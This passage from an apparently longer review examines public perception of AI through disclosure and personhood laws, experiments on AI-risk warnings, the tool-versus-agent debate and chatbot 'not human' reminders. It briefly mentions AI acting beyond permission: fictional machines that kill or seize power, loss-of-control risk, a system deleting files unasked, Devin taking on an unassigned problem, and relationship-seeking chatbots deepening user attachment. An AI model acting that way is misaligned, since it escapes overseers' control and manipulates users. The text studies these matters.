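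But people may also have relaxed because they found computers useful, or because the machines on their desks followed instructions. The history of fiction favors the last explanation. As real computers were spreading to offices and schools, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) featured computers with goals of their own. HAL 9000 commits murder in the first, and a computer seizes power in the second. Audiences seem to have stopped finding real computers monstrous while still enjoying stories about machines that act as agents.

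Headlines and films show what editors and directors thought would interest people, not how frightened the public was. Measuring how that fear changed would require surveys with the same questions from the 1940s onward. Even then, the history of office computers may be a poor guide to AI, because people came to see those computers as tools and may not see a coding system that works overnight on its own plan the same way.

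### Laws on disclosure

Lawmakers and courts have to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong, so they can't leave every unclear case open. Their decisions record how institutions handle AI's unclear status, but they don't directly show how anyone feels about it.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act, this duty applies from August 2, 2026. The Act's preamble refers to the risks of impersonation and deception.

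California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only when the purpose is to sell them something or influence their vote. These limits make more sense if the law was meant to prevent fraud, since lawmakers who mainly wanted to keep people from confusing machines with humans would have had no reason to restrict it to sales and voting.

Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human. In October 2026 it added a law that bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, starting January 1 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The ban covers posing as a human, but Governor Kathy Hochul's stated reason for it was "too many tragic incidents" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). In September, California passed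 a related law that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. Levy also describes a lawsuit by eight states accusing OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults.

The stated reasons for these laws are therefore mostly fraud, deception and child safety. Classification matters in all of them. For example, a child who thinks a chatbot is a real friend has put it in the wrong category. But lawmakers present such mistakes as a problem because of the harm they could cause.

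### Laws on personhood

Laws that deny AI legal personhood deal more directly with classification. A legal person can own property, make contracts and be sued. Companies, as well as humans, can be legal persons.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) treats these laws as responses to the question of AI personhood, but both also cover much else. Idaho's includes animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and Utah's includes land, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Nobody is confused about whether a lake is a tool or an agent, though campaigners in several countries have sought legal rights for rivers and lakes. The laws seem meant to prevent personhood from being extended to anything new, so they are weak evidence of unease about AI in particular.

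As introduced in 2025, Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property or serving as company officers, and make people and companies responsible for any harm the systems cause. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the legislative session closes at the end of December 2026. Most of it is about liability. If an AI could own a business, its maker might blame the AI for losses that the AI could never repay. The bill would also bar AI systems from marrying, which has more to do with who counts as a person than with liability, but also matters in practice because spouses can gain control over each other's money and medical care.

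### A proposal for categories in between

Ning and Ding think the law needs more than two categories. They propose scoring each system as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: computing, physical presence, social ties, and thinking, which includes setting goals. The pattern of scores places the system in one of three tiers:

- *Confined Actors*, such as factory robots and diagnostic software, have few social ties. They would face stricter product liability and safety certification.
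- *Socially-Aware Interactors*, such as companion robots and AI tutors, form relationships with people. Their makers would owe users duties of care, and the systems would have some protection against arbitrary shutdown.
- *CPST-Integrated Agents*, named after the four dimensions (cyber, physical, social and thinking), would score "deep" on all of them. None may exist yet. They would receive a limited form of legal personhood, similar to a company's.

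Ning and Ding's tiers depend most on social ties. A coding system that works all night on its own plan could count as a Confined Actor, which they describe as an advanced tool, because it has no body and few relationships. A much simpler companion robot would be in a higher tier. A cleaning robot could move up a tier without any technical change if its elderly owner came to rely on it for company.

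The proposal gives unclear cases a place in law, but Ning and Ding acknowledge that nobody has validated the scores. They also don't test whether the new categories would make people less uneasy or change how much oversight they want. Lawmakers can also regulate AI without such categories. The AI Act bases most of its rules on how people use a system and how much harm it could do, so lawmakers don't have to decide what kind of thing the system is.

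### Why fitting Douglas's pattern proves little

Almost any law about AI would match something on Douglas's list of responses to anomalies, so the fact that these laws match it is weak evidence of why lawmakers passed them. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines settles on one interpretation. A ban on certain features for children resembles avoidance, and a new legal tier creates a separate category for the anomaly.

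Lawmakers also require disclosure for things that nobody finds anomalous. Many countries require publishers to label paid advertisements that look like news articles, because readers might otherwise mistake them for journalism and trust them too much. A chatbot disclosure law could likewise be meant to prevent misplaced trust, rather than to address unease about what chatbots are.

The reasons lawmakers give aren't conclusive either. A governor who finds humanlike machines disturbing might still talk about child safety because it persuades more voters. Lawmakers may also not know what bothers them, as Carroll argued was true of horror audiences.

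Stronger evidence would come from cases where the explanations predict different laws. Researchers could compare when states acted. If states acted after lawsuits and children's deaths, harm was probably the main cause. If they acted after chatbots became more humanlike, but without new reports of harm, anomaly would be a better explanation. Researchers could also look for rules that separate humans from machines where nobody is at risk of deception or injury, such as a ban on human names for plainly labeled office software. Concerns about fraud, liability and child safety would give lawmakers little reason to pass such a rule.

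## Tests of warnings: which raise concern and which misfire

Lawmakers who require chatbots to identify themselves assume that people will react to the warning as intended. Campaigners who say that AI could cause a catastrophe assume the same. But a warning can misfire, meaning that it fails to raise concern or support for action, or moves them in the wrong direction. Critics describe four ways this could happen with AI:

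- People dismiss the warning as science fiction.
- The warning frightens people without offering a remedy, so they give up or stop listening.
- It moves blame from companies to machines.
- It advertises the product, since an AI that could end civilization must be impressive.

The claim about advertising is still only an argument, but experiments bear on the other three.

### Fear with and without a remedy

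One experiment with 1,200 Americans compared three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. All three explained that AI seems to be advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a disaster if people misuse them or lose control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasized promising work on reducing them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. A control group read no article.

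The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. The hopeful article raised it most, though the differences between the articles could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would work better and found the article more credible, which seems to have made up for its weaker effect on fear. The fearful article had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People supported the pause more if they felt more afraid and less if they felt more hopeful.

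So the fearful article didn't misfire, even though it offered no remedy. It also slightly raised people's intentions to read and talk about AI risks. But support for oversight depends on whether people believe it would work, as well as on perceived risk. Support for a pause may depend less on that belief, since a pause doesn't require a competent new agency.

The experiment used only one article for each tone, so the articles may have differed in more than their emotional appeal. The researcher also tested many outcomes, which makes some chance findings likely.

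A larger experiment, from May 2024, tested warnings about more ordinary harms. About 1,700 Americans read a mock news article on either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education, while 1,330 others read only a short definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 but didn't reduce support for regulation.

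The article about risks changed support for AI development about three times as much as support for regulation. Many people may have already favored regulation, leaving less room for support to rise. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent under 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. So the article groups may have ended up with more careful readers than the control group, which could have affected the comparison.

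### Dismissed as science fiction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that films like *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* help people picture a loss of control over AI, but leave the impression that such a loss belongs in stories about supervillains. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly worried that most popular ideas about AI come from science fiction and distract people from what the technology can currently do.

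Some commentators dismiss warnings in roughly this way. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a Washington Post article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". But people who already oppose a warning may call it fantasy even if films haven't influenced them.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closer to testing the effect of films. In March 2020, they gave 1,936 US adults a definition of AI. Participants also read that AI could improve lives and solve many problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both statements, or neither. The researchers combined these texts with pictures of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, friendly household robots, or film villains (including a Terminator robot), or showed no pictures. Participants then rated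 how much they supported developing and funding AI and opposed banning it, which gave a score from 0 to 4.

The warning paired with a Terminator produced the lowest support of all 16 combinations (2.22), and the optimistic text paired with Alexa and Siri produced the highest (2.70). Each combination had only about 120 people, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but there is no sign that film villains weakened the warning by making people dismiss it. Across all the texts, the pictures made no clear difference.

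The experiment measured support for AI but not perceived risk. Someone could find a robot uprising ridiculous and still support AI a little less after seeing a picture of the Terminator. Participants also saw the pictures before most people had used a chatbot, and film villains might seem less relevant once people are familiar with a real AI product.

More recent evidence suggests that existential warnings are less effective than others, but doesn't explain why. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilize people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. This could be because people associate existential risk with films, but Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with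 dangers they have never experienced. People might also believe a warning about extinction but see nothing they could do about it. Comparing themes can't show which of these explanations are right.

Fiction can be persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion and policy. Their explanation is that audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, AI warnings are weakened by the lack of a precedent, not by their resemblance to films.

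Stories can also make the danger easier to imagine. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* measured concern among 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia before and after they read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, and stories about individual victims increased it more than stories about statistics. People found the individual stories more vivid, which statistically explained the difference. The comparison between stories is more convincing than the overall increase, because people who answer the same question before and after a frightening story can guess which answer the researchers expect.

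### Whether existential warnings distract from other harms

Another common objection is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read five news headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

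The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. The table shows how the headlines changed ratings of those harms.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Clear after adjusting for the number of tests? |
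|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | yes |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | no |
| 2 | Impact if they happen | 1–10 | −0.42 | borderline |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | no |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | no |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | no |
| 3 | Impact if they happen | 1–10 | +0.11 | no |

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the objection predicts, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes described the existential risks as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the study. Any bias Hoes had probably didn't favor this result.

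The experiments are less informative about governments and newspapers, where existential warnings might still crowd out other subjects. A reader can worry about extinction and discrimination at the same time, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a legislature has limited time for debate.

### Advertising the product's power

Hoes and Gilardi also cite the criticism that existential warnings serve the interests of technology companies. For example, if a company says its next system could be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, investors may conclude that the system is extremely capable, and governments may conclude that they need the company's advice.

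Existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but this doesn't show that warnings work as advertisements, because any successful warning about catastrophe would do the same. A warning works as an advertisement only if it makes people more eager to buy the product, invest in the company or trust it with decisions. The article about AI's risks to jobs and health care had the opposite effect, making people less supportive of developing AI, but it described AI as harmful in ordinary ways, not as overwhelmingly powerful. To test the criticism, researchers would need to show people a company's own warning about its system's power and ask whether they would pay for the system or buy the company's shares.

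### What the tool view hides

Warnings can also fail because of how the audience already thinks about AI. The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, describes several "cultural mindsets" in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). These are assumptions that people use without noticing.

People with the "AI as innovation" mindset see technology as a tool for making life easier, so they consider its purpose basically good. They picture AI answering questions or writing text. They are less likely to think of systems that predict where crime will happen or which patients need extra care, though the institute considers these more harmful. Someone who finds a chatbot convenient might therefore not connect a warning about AI with a denied insurance claim.

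People also tend to see technology as objective. When a tool that seems good and objective causes harm, they assume somebody misused it. They blame that person instead of the company that made the tool, and they underestimate the need for industry-wide rules.

The "AI versus humans" mindset adds to fears that AI will take jobs and make people lazier, dumber and worse at relationships. It also makes AI seem more independent than it is, because it leaves out the people who choose the data, design the system and decide how to use the results.

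Thinking of AI as a tool can therefore shift attention from companies to users, while thinking of it as an opponent can shift attention to the machine. The "Dr. AI" experiment tentatively supports the second effect, since students held the company somewhat less responsible for past harm when the wording presented the AI as an agent.

According to the FrameWorks Institute, everyone holds several mindsets, some of which conflict. The same person could see AI as a convenience when drafting an email and as a rival when reading about layoffs.

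The institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups, this definition reassured participants who had said that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. The institute considers that a success, because the conversation could then turn to discrimination and other present harms.

The reassurance may have been a mistake, though. According to the definition, AI has no awareness, but people who fear a takeover worry about what AI might do, and a system can pursue a goal without being conscious. Participants who felt calmer after reading the definition had learned nothing about whether AI systems can act without permission. If they had good reason to worry about that, the definition made them complacent. The institute also warns that the definition may make AI seem objective and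 free of errors.

In surveys that the FrameWorks Institute ran between July 2022 and March 2023, messages about the people behind AI lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6%. Such messages are harder to apply to systems that now work for hours alone. The surveys also measured support for policies, such as letting citizens sue companies whose AI products harm them, but the published graphs show only changes in beliefs about AI. We therefore can't tell from them whether correcting those beliefs increases support for oversight.

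### The dispute over "agent" and "tool"

The historian Yuval Harari wants the public to think of AI in almost the opposite way. He said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself. He thinks this is why AI could take power away from people.

In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) argues that it is a mistake to think of AI as an agent. Margaryan says that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own behavior and reflects on it, and that current machines can't do this. Margaryan also objects to calling AI a collaborator, because genuine collaborators have a similar capacity for responsibility. Treating AI as a tool keeps attention on human purposes and on people's power to question and govern the technology.

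Marcus, in *Stop Treating AI Models Like People*, adds a practical reason to avoid the word "agent". The more agency people wrongly attribute to AI, the more easily others can defraud them, and the more they may trust bad medical or financial advice.

Harari and Margaryan disagree partly over definitions. Harari describes what AI systems do, while Margaryan describes what it takes to be an agent in the full human sense. When Devin starts on a problem nobody assigned to it, it makes a decision in Harari's sense, even if it doesn't reflect on its behavior as Margaryan requires.

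Margaryan also describes AI as a tool that *should* remain under human control. Someone could share that goal but think the word "tool" makes it harder to reach. People don't usually expect a tool to do things they didn't ask for, so they may not check whether it has. Harari's wording prepares them better for that danger, though Margaryan's is a better reminder that someone built the system and chose how to use it.

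A warning doesn't need to call AI a tool or an agent. It could say that a company's system can delete files without asking, and that the company must pay for the damage if it does. Journalists can also write about danger without presenting AI as an agent. *Exploring AI identity* (2025) found that news sites in Singapore portrayed chatbots and similar systems as tools rather than social actors, yet wrote more about their risks and regulation after ChatGPT came out.

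### The same danger with different descriptions

To test whether AI's category changes how people react to a warning, researchers need to keep the stated danger the same and vary only the category. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) came closest to this in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*. In their first experiment, 862 people in Germany read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version emphasized progress and the other emphasized risks, such as harm and unclear accountability. Within each version, the wording made the chatbot sound humanlike (warm and empathetic), machinelike (precise and objective) or neither.

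The table shows how much more people trusted AI, on a seven-point scale, than those who read the risk version without either description. The values are sums of the published regression coefficients and apply to people with average AI competence.

| | Neither description | Humanlike | Machinelike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk version | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Progress version | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

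Emphasizing risk noticeably lowered trust only when the article didn't describe the chatbot as humanlike or machinelike. With either description, trust was about the same whether or not the article emphasized risk. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the descriptions reassured people who had read about risks.

These results give little support to anomaly theory. Under this theory, people should have trusted the humanlike chatbot less than the one with neither description, because an empathetic machine, unlike a precise one, mixes two categories. They seem to have trusted it slightly more, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

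However, "empathetic" and "precise" are both compliments, so they may have made the chatbot seem more capable as well as more human or more mechanical. Neither word described it as an agent with its own goals, and the researchers asked about trust, credibility, usefulness and intention to use AI, not about regulation.

The FrameWorks surveys included two nearly identical warnings about biased data, one of which added that AI lacks awareness, followed by questions about support for strict rules. The analysis compared each warning with no message, but the published results include no direct comparison of the two. Even that comparison would concern consciousness more than agency.

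A better test would use the same warning throughout, for example that a hospital's AI system could give thousands of patients the wrong dose, and vary only whether the hospital treats the system as equipment or as a member of staff. If this difference changed people's support for inspections but not how capable they thought the system was, category would affect support independently of perceived ability.

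### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

The regular reminders that New York and California require of some chatbots are meant to prevent emotional dependence as well as deception. The assumption is that people will feel less attached if they keep in mind that the chatbot can't feel anything for them.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes a 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute the value of such reminders. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip about them. Confiding increases closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment.

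On this argument, these users already categorize the chatbot correctly, so the reminder addresses a mistake they haven't made. The chatbot still affects them much as a friend would. Public Citizen, a US advocacy group, similarly argues that even a clearly labeled chatbot can make people believe there is a sentient mind behind it.

Chatbot experiments suggest that labels affect people's emotional responses somewhat, but often less than the chatbot's manner does. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), people understood a chatbot's feelings slightly less when it had no human identity (*d* = 0.24, calculated from the published averages) and shared those feelings less (*d* = 0.37). How much emotion the chatbot expressed made a larger difference to how well people understood its feelings (*d* = 0.65). A company could therefore comply with a reminder law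 and still encourage attachment through the way its chatbot talks.

Silva Luna and colleagues found something similar in their second experiment, in which 868 people chatted with one of two chatbots. "Kai" had a human picture and a warm style, while "InfoBot" had a picture of a computer chip and a factual style. People felt less personally connected to InfoBot, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but trusted it about as much as Kai. Making a chatbot seem more like a machine may reduce attachment without making users more careful about what it tells them. Because the name, picture and style all changed together, we can't tell from this experiment what a reminder alone would do.

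Changing a chatbot's behavior can also change how people categorize it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a four-week randomized trial with 2,026 UK adults, in which an AI designed to seek a relationship seemed more like a friend and less like a tool. It also increased people's attachment, including their willingness to rely on the AI and tell it personal things. Attachment was highest when the relationship-seeking was moderate rather than strongest. A rule about this behavior would address the cause of the attachment more directly than a reminder.

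The possible harm of reminders is harder to measure. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry that telling a lonely person that their main source of support isn't human will make them feel lonelier and, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, gives an example of this kind of sadness. One participant told a chatbot, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI," and explained that there seemed to be no one else. But this person felt sad without a reminder, and loneliness may have caused both the sadness and the venting.

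This argument rests on related evidence, not on a measured effect of reminders. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study how reminders affect dependence and how best to word them. They expect a reminder to do less harm during an ordinary conversation than when someone is describing their loneliness. Researchers could vary the timing and measure distress, attachment and trust separately. Researchers should also separate users who think the chatbot may be a person from those who know it isn't, because a reminder gives only the first group new information.
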